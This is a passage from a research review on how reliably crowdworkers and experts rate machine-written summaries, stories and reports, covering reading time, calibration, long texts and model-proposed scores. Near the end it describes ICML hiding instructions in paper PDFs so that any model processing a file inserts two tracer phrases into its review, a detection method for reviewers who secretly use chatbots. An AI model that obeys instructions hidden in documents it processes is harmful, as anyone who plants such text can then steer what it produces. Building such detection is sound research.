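For a direct comparison, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues hired six raters from the same freelance marketplace, one of whom had also written some of the summaries. They first tested the raters on control questions. Each rater then judged the same 100 pairs, and overall they preferred the writers' and the model's summaries equally often. The skilled freelancers and the crowdworkers reached much the same result, though the crowdworkers had scored summaries one at a time.

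Each rater consistently preferred either the writers or the model, and these preferences cancelled out to produce the even split. A different choice of six raters could therefore have given either side a clear win. Alpha was only 0.07 for overall preference, lower than for almost any group of crowdworkers in this section, but 0.32 for which summary contained more facts. The rater who had also written summaries preferred the model in 57 percent of pairs, even though this rater paraphrased heavily as a writer and the model copied much more from the articles.

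### Crowdworkers and experts on recent models

In studies from 2025 and 2026, experts still find many errors in crowdworkers' judgements, and the two groups agree poorly on related tasks. Direct comparisons on summaries from current models are rare. Researchers often decide in advance to use experts. For example, *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* cites Gillick and Liu and SummEval as its reason for using them.

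*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) describes a travel company that wanted to check short hotel descriptions a language model had written from longer ones. The researchers asked 124 Prolific workers to mark any passage that the longer description did not support. Each worker also got two examples with obvious errors, such as a Dubai hotel with views of the Hudson River. Only 24 percent of the workers handled both correctly, even though they were offered a bonus for doing so.

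Experts at the company then checked 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them. These mistaken markings were more common when the source description was longer. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a piece of information marked it as wrong, although the instructions had encouraged them to use the browser's search function. They advise against using crowdworkers for tasks with longer inputs and judgements that may be subjective.

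Two groups of crowdworkers had marked the same texts, and their marks overlapped slightly more on long descriptions than on short ones. As in SummEval, agreement among crowdworkers did not mean they were right. The experts checked only passages that workers had marked, so the study measures how often crowdworkers marked errors that weren't there, but not how many real errors they missed.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers compare human reference summaries with those of five recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Three workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked the six summaries. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 percent of cases. They also scored the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but scored GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus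 4.6 higher for coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points.

These crowdworkers distinguished between content and readability, which Gillick and Liu's workers had seemed unable to do. Scoring the qualities separately may have helped, though the workers in 2010 and in SummEval had done that too. Liu and colleagues also monitored alpha and report values of at least 0.7, compared with 0.49 in SummEval. But the main human evaluation used only crowdworkers, so it cannot show how closely their judgments matched those of experts.

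Experts and crowdworkers have also judged the same material in related tasks. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares their ratings of supportive messages on components of several empathy frameworks. Median agreement between the groups was 0.33, and crowdworkers gave systematically higher scores than experts, as they had in 2010. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers and language models labelled texts from 14 published papers. Their agreement with the human coders, measured by alpha, averaged 0.20 for the crowdworkers and 0.33 for the models. The crowdworkers agreed with the coders more closely than the models did in only three of the 14 papers.

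## Whether shallow reading explains the gap between crowdworkers and experts

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed sum per item, so they earn more per hour if they read less. It is natural to suspect that they disagree with experts because they have not read the texts properly. That explanation makes three claims:

- Crowdworkers read less of a text than experts do.
- Raters who read less give worse ratings.
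- The gap between crowdworkers and experts shrinks when both read the same amount.

Crowdworkers could skim and still give the ratings they would have given after reading everything, so evidence of skimming alone does not establish that it explains their gap with experts. Most of these studies also have to treat ratings further from the experts' as worse, because a story or summary has no correct score.

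### Time spent on short stories

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), in which Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rated the same stories through the same interface. The machine-written stories came from GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than current ones, and no story was longer than 150 words.

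The researchers took 200 prompts from a Reddit story-writing forum, each with a story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2. Raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Three teachers rated all 400 stories. Three crowdworkers rated each story for 20 cents apiece, and every experiment used new workers. In the main experiments, the workers came from English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90 percent.

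Mechanical Turk's logged work times were useless for checking who had read the stories, because many workers accept several tasks at once and do them one after another. A worker who accepts ten stories at once and spends 20 seconds on each logs 20 seconds for the first, 40 for the second and 200 for the last, an average of 110. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between one submission and the next. One worker's logged average was 360 seconds, but by this measure the mean was 22 seconds and the median 13, about a quarter of the time the fastest teacher took. At the reading speed Brysbaert gives for fiction, a 130-word story takes 30 seconds to read, not counting the time to score it.

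The researchers then removed everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds, which they call a low bar. This removed about 42 percent of ratings on average, ranging from 20 to 72 percent across experiments. Requiring 10,000 approved tasks and a 99 percent approval rate barely helped, as 35 percent of ratings still failed the cutoff. Approval rates are a poor measure of quality because employers seldom reject work.

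The average times seem to show the opposite:

| Average time per story | Human stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 135.3 s | 91.5 s |
| Teachers | 69.8 s | 87.3 s |

Crowdworkers apparently spent twice as long as teachers on the human stories, even after the researchers corrected for overlapping tasks. But a few very long times can greatly raise an average. Suppose four of ten workers take 13 seconds to rate a story, five take 60, and one takes 1,000 because of a break. The average is 135 seconds, although the median is 60 and four of the workers cannot have read the story. Karpinska and colleagues note that workers often accept several stories, wait, and then submit them in quick succession, which produces this kind of long recorded time.

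That habit makes the median imperfect too. If a worker reads and scores ten stories in ten browser tabs before submitting any of them, the nine gaps between submissions will each be a few seconds long. The 40-second filter may therefore have removed some people who had read every word.

Teachers slowed down on the GPT-2 stories, even though they rated that set second and were well practised by then. They did not know that a machine had written the stories, and they spent time trying to work out what the author had meant. Crowdworkers sped up, as a satisficing reader would on a text that makes little sense. But different workers rated the two sets, and a few long breaks could have shifted either average, so it is unclear whether individual workers gave up on the GPT-2 stories.

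Judging by these times, a large minority of crowd ratings probably came from people who had not read the story. The other workers may have read as carefully as the teachers. Experts can also be fast, like the 108-second rater described earlier.

### Whether fast workers give worse ratings

Karpinska and colleagues ran the human-story task on three separate days. On the second, when agreement was worst, they compared average scores with and without the fast workers:

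| Human stories | All workers | Without fast workers | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86 | 4.04 | 4.50 |
| Coherence | 3.92 | 4.33 | 4.38 |
| Relevance | 3.71 | 3.74 | 3.82 |
| Likability | 3.73 | 3.67 | 3.69 |

Removing the fast workers closed about nine tenths of the gap for coherence but little more than a quarter of it for grammar and relevance. Someone can judge grammar from a sentence or two but has to read several together to judge coherence, so it makes sense that speed affected coherence most. If the filter removed 42 percent of the ratings on that day too, the removed ones averaged about 3.35 for coherence, compared with an average of 3 for random clicking.

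The filter removed some workers rather than making anyone read more, so the result may reflect differences in ability or in how seriously people take the work. The comparison also covers only good stories. On a scale that ends at 5, careless ratings pull a good story's average down but would push a bad story's average up. The researchers do not report whether the remaining workers separated human from GPT-2 stories better, which would be a more useful test.

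*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports a similar correlation in a different task. Judges saw pairs of documents written under two conditions and picked the one they thought was human. Those who spent longer were more likely to pick documents from one of the conditions. The fastest quarter of judgements, made in under 10.6 seconds, were split almost evenly, at 51.6 percent. The fast judges apparently saw too little to tell the two kinds of document apart.

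Other data show no such link. Removing the fast workers did not improve agreement among Zhang and colleagues' unscreened crowdworkers. The researchers had more success with a statistical model that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of their answers. Keeping only the 19 percent of workers above a middling competence score raised alpha from 0.08 to 0.38. Some of that rise is automatic, because the model favours workers who agree with others, but the result suggests that time was a poor guide to who would rate consistently.

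The format of a rating task can matter more than the time it takes. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares two ways of rating outputs whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. Raters took a median of 4.73 minutes to score outputs with an expert-written rubric and 1.92 minutes to compare outputs directly, yet the direct comparisons recovered the intended order of quality better. Raters who hurry may still do worse than patient raters on the same task.

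### Getting crowdworkers to read more

A stronger test is to change how much crowdworkers read and check whether their ratings move towards the experts'. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) came close to this in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*. They paid workers 5 cents to rate the quality of a Wikipedia article and suggest improvements, then compared the ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators.

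In the first experiment, the workers' ratings correlated with the administrators' at 0.50. Nearly half of the suggestions were empty or copied, and workers finished 30 percent of the ratings in under a minute. Eight people produced 73 percent of the suspect responses.

In the second experiment, workers first had to count the article's references, images and sections and write four to six keywords summarising it. The median time rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds, useless comments fell to 2.5 percent, and the correlation with the administrators' ratings rose to 0.66.

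| | Free rating | Checkable questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 1:30 | 4:06 |
| Finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Useless comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Correlation with administrators | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The improvement fits the reading explanation, but there were only 14 articles. The 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.66 therefore runs from roughly 0.20 to 0.88, and the rise from 0.50 could easily be chance. The questions also discouraged cheating and directed workers' attention to references and structure, which the administrators also considered, so they may have helped without increasing reading. Four minutes is enough to read about 980 words at normal speed, and the articles included a long one on Germany, so many workers must still have skimmed.

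Requiring raters to correct a text may also make their scores more consistent. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), crowdworkers scored summaries and had to correct any summary they marked down. This requirement significantly reduced the variation between workers' scores. The researchers did not compare those scores with experts' scores, so the result is evidence only about consistency. It also doesn't show that the workers read more carefully, because someone who wants to avoid correcting a summary can give it a high score.

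*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found a large gap between experts and crowdworkers despite having more precautions against shallow reading than most studies. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading creative writing programmes and 516 general readers, all college graduates recruited on Prolific, to compare excerpts of up to 450 words by human writers and by AI models imitating famous authors. Everyone had to justify each choice in two or three sentences with evidence from the text. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their reasons.

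The results are odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means readers favoured the AI text and a figure below 1 means they favoured the human text.

| Writing quality | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI given instructions and examples | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| AI also trained on the author's complete works | 1.87 | 5.42 |

The 30-second limit does not guarantee much reading. At 260 words a minute, two full-length excerpts totaling 900 words take about three and a half minutes to read, and a reader covers only 130 words in 30 seconds. The written reasons are a better safeguard against skimming, though a reader can find evidence for a reason in the first paragraph.

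General readers were clearly responding to the texts, however. They were evenly divided on which excerpt better matched the famous author's style when the AI had only instructions and examples (an odds ratio of 1.06), but the ratio rose to 16.65 when the AI had also trained on the author's books. If they had ignored the texts, the ratio would have stayed near 1 in both cases. They agreed with each other very little about quality, with a kappa of 0.08 against 0.41 for the trained writers, but on average they preferred the AI texts, which would not happen if they were clicking carelessly.

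### Seeing stories side by side

Crowdworkers may also rate differently from experts because they don't know what a 3 or a 5 should mean. A rater who has seen only weak stories may give the best of them a 5, while one who has seen only good stories may give the same story a 2. Learning to use the scale consistently is called calibration.

The teachers in the study by Karpinska and colleagues said they needed 10 to 20 stories to calibrate their ratings. Most crowdworkers rated only one or two, so even those who read every word had little chance to calibrate. The same teachers also rated both the human and GPT-2 stories, while different crowdworkers rated each set. Some of the teachers' advantage could therefore come from the study's design.

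Karpinska and colleagues tested this by showing new workers, with the same qualifications, the human story and the GPT-2 story for each prompt together. The table shows how many more points raters gave the human stories than the GPT-2 stories. For crowdworkers who saw one story at a time, the figures use the average human-story score over the three days.

| Human score minus GPT-2 score | Crowdworkers, one story at a time | Crowdworkers, side by side | Teachers |
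|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

When stories were shown one at a time, the crowdworkers' difference was between an eighth and a third as large as the teachers'. When stories were shown side by side, it was about two thirds as large. Neither group found a meaningful difference in grammar, which GPT-2 handled well.

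The side-by-side workers earned 35 cents for two stories, less per story than before, so they had no extra reason to read carefully. Karpinska and colleagues do not report how long these workers took, and comparing two stories may have made them read more of each. But they may also have needed to read less, because many of the GPT-2 stories stopped following the prompt very quickly, and a rater who reads two openings together can see which one has done so.

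Training and discussion also help experts. SummEval's experts received new instructions after their first round, while its crowdworkers had no second round. *HaRiM+* (2022) gives these instructions as a reason to trust the experts over the crowdworkers.

### Fluency, knowledge and taste

Crowdworkers may read a whole text and still let good writing influence how they judge its content. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that raters may be more likely to believe confidently stated claims, and may take complex language as a sign that the writer is knowledgeable.

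In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers rated short answers with several major factual errors almost as accurate as correct short answers. The answers' Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins in paired comparisons, were 955 and 963, so the correct answer would win about 51 percent of the time. Experts were much better at finding the errors, though they also missed some. The answers were short, so most crowdworkers probably read far enough to reach the errors. They may not have known enough to recognise them, or may not have checked.

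Specialist training matters in other tasks. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* suggests that crowdworkers overrated supportive messages because they gave the writer credit for good intentions, whereas the experts applied formal definitions of empathy to the words. Rereading the messages would not teach crowdworkers those definitions.

Some of the gap may come from a difference in taste. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled the preferences of individual readers in five collections of story ratings and found two main groups of readers. One consisted largely of lay readers and valued accessible, linguistically rich text. If lay readers like different stories from experts, making them read more carefully could even widen the gap, because they would see more clearly which stories they prefer.

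Reading effort partly overlaps with these other causes. A rater who has only skimmed a text can judge little besides its style, so skimming could be one reason crowdworkers reward fluent writing. Ratings from people who never saw the source text help show how much this matters.

### Rating summaries without the article

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of rating summaries in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, while building a benchmark called RoSE. Two of these show how much crowdworkers use the source article. In one, workers read the article and scored from 1 to 5 how well each summary captured the article's key points. In the other, workers did not see the article and were asked to imagine that each text summarised a longer news story and say how good they thought it was.

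Liu and colleagues had workers from the same screened pool rate 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles, either with or without the article, and collected three scores per summary. The systems' average scores with and without the article had a correlation of 0.926. Both sets of scores also correlated with the average length of each system's summaries, at 0.875 with the article and 0.833 without it.

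For individual summaries, scores given with and without the article had a correlation of only 0.526, but noise alone could account for the difference between them. Workers agreed less with each other when they had the article (alpha of 0.22) than when they didn't (0.35). By the standard formula, averages of three such scores have reliabilities of about 0.46 and 0.61. Two measurements with those reliabilities would have a correlation of about √(0.46 × 0.61) = 0.53 even if they measured exactly the same thing. This is a rough calculation, because Liu and colleagues computed the correlation within each article and alpha over all the scores.

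Four workers who had each rated around 20 examples both with and without the article showed a similar pattern. Their scores with the article had an average correlation of 0.404 with their own scores without it, but only 0.188 with the average scores of other workers who had the article. A worker's general taste in summaries predicted their ratings better than the judgement of others who had the same article.

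Some workers may have skipped the article and rated the summary alone. Others may have read the article in full but still preferred longer, more informative-looking summaries. Liu and colleagues report no reading times, so we cannot tell which was more common. It is also possible that all 12 systems summarised the articles about equally well, so reading the article gave even careful workers little reason to change their ratings. Ruling this out would have required experts to rate the same summaries with and without the article. If the article changed the experts' ratings but not the crowdworkers', the crowdworkers were failing to use it.

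Asking workers to read an article did not ensure that it affected their ratings, and anyone using such ratings could not detect this problem from a high correlation between two groups of workers.

### How much of the gap reading could explain

The GPT-2 stories allow a rough estimate. Suppose that the 42 percent of ratings from fast workers had nothing to do with the story, and that all the other workers rated exactly like the teachers. The difference between human and GPT-2 stories would then be 58 percent of the difference the teachers found:

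| | Teachers' difference | Expected from the crowd | Observed, one story at a time | Share of the shortfall explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Relevance | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 49% |
| Likability | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 48% |

On these assumptions, failing to read explains about half to three fifths of the shortfall. The real share could be smaller, because some fast workers probably read part of the story or had read it before submitting in a burst. It could be larger if some of the slower workers skimmed. The side-by-side workers were slightly above the expected figures, which is consistent with poor calibration causing much of the rest of the shortfall.

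The estimate applies to stories of at most 150 words and to workers who had passed only basic checks. Shallow reading probably explains less of the gap when researchers screen workers more strictly, because screening removes many of those who barely read. It also doesn't easily explain the results in SummEval, where the crowdworkers' average scores were fairly reliable but unrelated to the experts'. Workers who clicked at random would not have agreed with each other so well. Skimming could explain that result only if the workers skimmed in similar ways and were misled in the same direction.

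None of these studies varied reading and expertise independently. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning the members of each group, crowdworkers and experts, either to read as they liked or to go through the whole text before they could rate it. Both groups would use the same texts and interface, and would first rate the same 20 practice items so that differences in calibration did not affect the comparison. Suppose the crowd's human–machine difference was 0.20 when they read freely and 0.35 when they had to read everything, while the experts' was 0.65 both times. The gap between the groups would fall from 0.45 to 0.30, so reading would account for a third of the original gap.

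Another group of experts should see each story for only about 20 seconds. If their ratings resembled the crowdworkers', that would be strong evidence that shallow reading explains the gap. If they still separated good stories from bad ones, their advantage would have to come from knowing what to look for.

Forcing people to read has drawbacks. Kapelner and Chandler tried something similar in a 2010 Mechanical Turk survey, fading the questions in at 250 words a minute. The answers improved somewhat, but more people dropped out. If the least patient workers drop out only when they are forced to read everything, the forced-reading group will look better because its remaining workers are more patient. Researchers would have to count the dropouts and check whether they differed from those who stayed. They would also need questions about the content, because a worker can wait for the last paragraph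 to appear without reading any of the text.

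## Texts too long for raters to read in full

Researchers can make raters read a 150-word story to the end, but rarely a novel, which would take each rater most of a working day. Many texts that models now write or summarise fall between those lengths. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) lists eight collections of documents with long summaries, and the average document length ranges from about 1,300 words for legislative bills to 7,600 for government reports.

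Other lengths are given in tokens, the units in which language models process text, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The books in *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a study of book summaries, average 121,000 tokens. Models also write long research reports that cite sources found by searching the web. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes 640 of these reports, with a median length of about 9,610 tokens. Most were in Chinese, so the table gives the word count of an English report with the same number of tokens.

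| Text | Length in words | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical article and its summary | 3,300 | 14 min |
| Science fiction story and its summary | 5,400 | 21 min |
| Government report and its summary | 8,100 | 34 min |
| Research report by a model | 7,200 | 30 min |
| Novel | 91,000 | 5.8 h |

The times use Brysbaert's average reading speeds for non-fiction and fiction. The first three rows include time to read the source document, because a rater must know what it says to judge whether a summary is accurate. Reading two research reports to compare them takes about an hour.

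### Judging a summary clause by clause

Researchers usually don't ask people to judge long summaries. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that used datasets with summaries averaging at least 150 words. About 73 percent had no human judgement of a long summary, since 101 papers had no human raters and another 17 had them only for short summaries. Of the remaining 44, only 12 reported how well raters agreed, and 37 had raters judge each summary as a whole.

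Krishna and colleagues tested an alternative on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. They split each summary into units, mostly single clauses, and asked freelancers with relevant experience whether the source supported each one. A summary's score was the percentage of its units that the source supported, so 17 supported units out of 20 gave 85. Three people judged each summary this way, and three others scored the accuracy of the summary as a whole. The table shows the standard deviation between raters' scores on a 100-point scale.

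| Summaries | Whole summary | Unit by unit |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Articles, with copying from the source limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Raters' scores were closer together when they judged units, partly because an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than one overall score. If raters read nothing and marked each of 20 units as supported with a probability of 80 percent, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 points, although the raters would agree on individual units no more than chance predicts.

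In a second experiment, Krishna and colleagues put errors into 50 units and left 50 others alone. Raters classified 93 percent of the units correctly, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.71. This is better evidence that people can judge units consistently, though inserted errors may be easier to find than those that models make.

Judging by units also prevents raters from stopping early, because they have to give an answer for every unit. They can still answer without checking the source. To try to make checking easier, Krishna and colleagues highlighted the source sentences that seemed to match each unit. This reduced the median time per unit from 116 to 85 seconds on the first five units, but over the whole task raters with highlights were slightly slower (48 seconds against 41) and no more accurate.

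Krishna and colleagues asked five raters whether the highlights were enough to judge by. Three said no, and the other two said sometimes. One rater had started by skimming but decided it was easier to read the whole document first. Four of the five regularly used the browser's search function. The researchers recommend telling raters to read the entire source.

### A random half and the first half

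Since long summaries have many units, Krishna and colleagues also tested whether raters could judge only some of them. They drew a different random subset of the existing judgements for each rater and compared the resulting scores with those from all the units. With half the units, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.78 and 0.89, and the standard deviation between raters rose by 30 to 40 percent.

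These correlations are probably a little high, because each full score includes the half it was compared with. Judging only half the units may also save much less than half the time. Raters would still have to read the source, and the raters here, who judged every unit, got faster as they came to know it.

Raters who judge a random half of a text get the correct score on average, but raters who judge only the first half may not. Suppose a summary has 20 units and four are wrong, one in the first half and three in the second, so the correct score is 80. A rater who judges ten random units will get 80 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, and averaging over ten such raters reduces that to about 3. A rater who judges the first ten units gets 90. Ten raters who all stop there also get 90, so adding raters makes the score look more certain without correcting it.

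In a random sample, every unit has the same chance of selection, regardless of its content or position. A reader who stops early always misses the end. Skimmers who choose their own passages fall between these two cases because they see some of every part but pick what looks promising.

Random sampling works poorly when errors are rare. If one of a text's 20 units is wrong, a rater who judges a random half of them has an even chance of missing it, and three raters with independent samples will all miss it one time in eight. Krishna and colleagues note this limit and add that the summarizers of the time made many errors. Raters judging output from today's better models would need larger samples.

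### Raters who had already read the book

Most of the work in evaluating a book summary is reading the book. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) avoided this by giving four experienced proofreaders only the summaries of 100 recent books. The books averaged 190,000 tokens. The proofreaders marked every confusing passage and wrote a question about it. In one summary, a character marries his brother to a woman who seems to be their mother, and the proofreader asked how a mother and son could marry.

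Proofreading each summary took about 30 minutes and cost $15. Most of that time must have gone on marking and writing, since the summaries had at most about 900 words. Another proofreader checked the marked passages and agreed that 80 percent were confusing. But a reader without the book can find only errors that make a summary unclear or inconsistent, not false statements that fit the rest of it. The researchers did not test accuracy directly because the books were so long.

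Kim and colleagues found a way to test this the following year. They recruited 14 people who said they had read, for pleasure, at least one novel published in 2023 or 2024. Five models summarised each of 26 books, which were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, about 24 per summary. The raters labelled each claim as accurate, inaccurate, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations. They could search the full text as they worked.

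A rater took about 11 hours to judge the five summaries of a book, or more than five minutes per claim, and received $200. Raters marked 91 percent of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries as accurate, compared with 69 to 78 percent for the other four models.

Kim and colleagues consider it infeasible to pay people to read whole books just for an evaluation. At their hourly rate, 5.8 hours of reading would have added about $106 to the $200 per book. That may be affordable when one rater judges five summaries, but it is much harder to justify when several raters judge each book or when each rater judges only one summary.

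Reading the whole book mattered for catching many of the errors. Half of the inaccurate claims that the researchers analysed could only be refuted by indirect reasoning. For example, one summary claimed that a character was filled with admiration after meeting another writer at a literary event. The rater rejected this because nothing in the book shows any admiration, which a keyword search could not establish. The method's weakness is that nobody tested whether raters had read the books or how well they remembered them, although having to supply quotations would have exposed someone who knew nothing of the plot.

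### Research reports and professional work

Raters can't have already read a report that a model has just written, so researchers have to pay people to read it or do without a full reading. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five experts an average of $31 an hour to read three reports on the same scientific question and rank them gold, silver and bronze. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes. At an ordinary reading speed, that is enough time to read three reports of 3,600 to 4,000 words each, with none left for ranking them. Two experts ranked the reports on each of 200 questions, which must have taken at least 300 hours in total.

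In a second version, the experts also flagged irrelevant passages as they read, judged whether the report covered what they had expected, and checked whether the cited sources supported five to eight central claims. A set of three reports then took 90 minutes. Flagging irrelevant passages gives a rater a reason to read every passage, as judging clauses does.

When two experts simply ranked the reports, they gave the same verdict on only 55 percent of pairs, counting a tie against a win as a disagreement. Giving such cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9 percent. Hwang and colleagues also show that agreement is lower when the systems are similar in quality, so the rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people read. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), more than 70 raters with master's degrees judged reports, and agreement between people was 68 percent.

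One way to limit the reading is to judge only a few reports in great detail. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten raters with PhD-level training made 3,695 judgements on 12 reports, about 300 per report, of whether a report satisfied a specific criterion fully, partly or not at all. Their kappa was 0.84, far above the agreement on which report is better overall. It is easier to judge whether a report contains a particular point, and raters can often do so by searching the text. In *CompareDR* (2026), by contrast, a single reviewer judged all 80 pairs of reports that served as the human standard, so there is no second opinion to compare with.

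Judgements of professional work are the most expensive. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had experienced professionals compare deliverables such as slide decks, spreadsheets and written documents, without telling them whether a person or a model had made each one. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 in wages. Doing the task took a professional 404 minutes, so grading took more than a quarter as long as the work itself.

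Monitoring software recorded those 109 minutes, which presumably include time spent reading the request and reference files, and any breaks. The average over all comparisons was still more than an hour. Each model produced three deliverables for each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each deliverable. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a working year for one person. The experts had to write detailed justifications, which makes skimming harder. They agreed with each other 71 percent of the time.

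### When a model gives the first score

The NTCIR-19 organisers faced a similar workload. NTCIR is a series of shared tests for research on information access, and in this one ten teams built programs to score research reports. To measure how good the programs were, the organisers needed human scores for all 640 reports. At half an hour each, reading them all once in full would take about 320 hours.

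The organisers therefore used people in two ways. For readability, two people independently scored each report from 0 to 10, considering its structure, presentation and signs of bias, and a third settled large disagreements. For comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following, a program retrieved relevant evidence and a language model proposed scores. People then reviewed both and changed scores when they thought it necessary.

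When a reviewer checks a model's score, the final score is the model's judgment plus any corrections the reviewer thought necessary. Suppose a careful reader would give a report 5 for comprehensiveness and the model gives it 8. A reviewer who reads the whole report may lower the score to 5. One who reads only the passages chosen to support the score may find them convincing and leave the 8. A reviewer who does nothing also leaves the 8, so an unchanged score can mean either agreement or inattention. Comprehensiveness is especially hard to check from selected passages because they will not necessarily show what the report has left out.

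Chen and colleagues do not report how often reviewers changed the model's scores, how far they moved them, or how long they spent on each report. Their agreement figure, 0.76, is for the average of the two readability scores. By the standard formula, a single readability rater would have a reliability of about 0.61.

Hwang and colleagues found evidence that people defer to a model. They showed experts the cases where a model had disagreed with them about which passages were irrelevant, along with the model's reasons. The experts could keep their own answer, switch, or accept the model's answer as a matter of opinion. The experts kept their own answer only 15 to 17 percent of the time. Experts judging questions near their own field switched to the model's answer more often than those judging questions they had written on topics they knew intimately.

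Some of those switches were probably right, since the model may have noticed something the expert missed. But these experts had read the reports and formed a view before they saw the model's, whereas the NTCIR reviewers saw the model's score first and so had less of a view of their own to compare it with.

This matters because the organisers then ranked the teams' programs by how closely they matched the reference scores. Most of the programs were built on language models, so if the reference scores reflect a model's habits, a program that shares those habits will look more accurate than it is. The table shows the best result any team achieved for each quality. Accuracy is the share of report pairs that the program put in the same order as the reference.

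| Quality | Source of the reference score | Best accuracy | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Model, then people | 75% | 0.69 |
| Insight | Model, then people | 74% | 0.69 |
| Instruction following | Model, then people | 64% | 0.54 |
| Readability | People only | 69% | 0.52 |

The results for comprehensiveness and insight fit this worry, but those for instruction following do not, since programs matched the instruction-following scores about as poorly as they matched the readability scores. Readability may also be harder to judge. The organisers could settle the question by having people score a sample of reports without seeing the model's scores, then comparing the two sets. They could also give reviewers some deliberately wrong scores and count how many they correct.

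### Raters who use a chatbot without permission

Raters can also have a model do the reading without being asked to, and then nobody else knows that the score is partly the model's. The best-documented case is peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where reviewers read, score and comment on research papers. In 2026, some reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all, while others could use them for limited help.

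According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the organisers hid text in the PDF of every paper instructing any model that processed the file to include two particular phrases in its review. A person reading the PDF would not see this text. The organisers drew the two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A review that contained both was almost certainly written by a model that had read the file.

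This method caught 795 reviews, about 1 percent of all reviews at the conference, from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use models. According to ICML figures quoted in *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the episode, 51 of these reviewers had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

These numbers are a minimum. ICML points out that the trick was publicly known for most of the review period, was easy to get around, and may have caught only reviewers who gave the model the PDF and pasted its answer unchanged. A reviewer who asked for a summary and then wrote the review personally would probably escape detection without having read the paper. One critic told The Transmitter, in *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, that the method was a "poor mechanism" that did not address the larger problems of peer review. The researcher who led the ICML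 effort defended it as workable.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a much higher figure from an anonymous survey after the conference, in which 22.5 percent of responding reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. That includes any use, such as polishing a review's wording after reading every page, so it doesn't show how many delegated the reading. In a randomized experiment in the same work, the choice of policy had almost no effect on papers' scores. Help from a model may hardly change a reviewer's score, or the two groups may have behaved too similarly for a difference to appear.

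Most of the evidence that crowdworkers use language models comes from tasks in which they write text. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, most often to evaluate model output. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The paper also cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of crowdworkers rely on models to produce text, and a study in which 34 percent of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

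Researchers who noticed workers using chatbots relied mainly on a machine-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64 percent. Neither sign proves chatbot use, and fast completion could equally mean that a worker skimmed. Velutharambath and colleagues treat it as a sign of low effort whatever the cause. A minimum reading time doesn't prevent chatbot use either, because a worker can wait before submitting the chatbot's answer.

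When raters only pick the better of two responses, they produce no writing that could be checked for signs of AI use. One solution is to detect when they copy the text. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which had people rate social media posts, banned the use of AI, blocked known browser programs that complete tasks automatically, and discarded answers to items whose text the rater had selected and copied. This catches raters who paste the text into a chatbot, but not those who photograph the screen.

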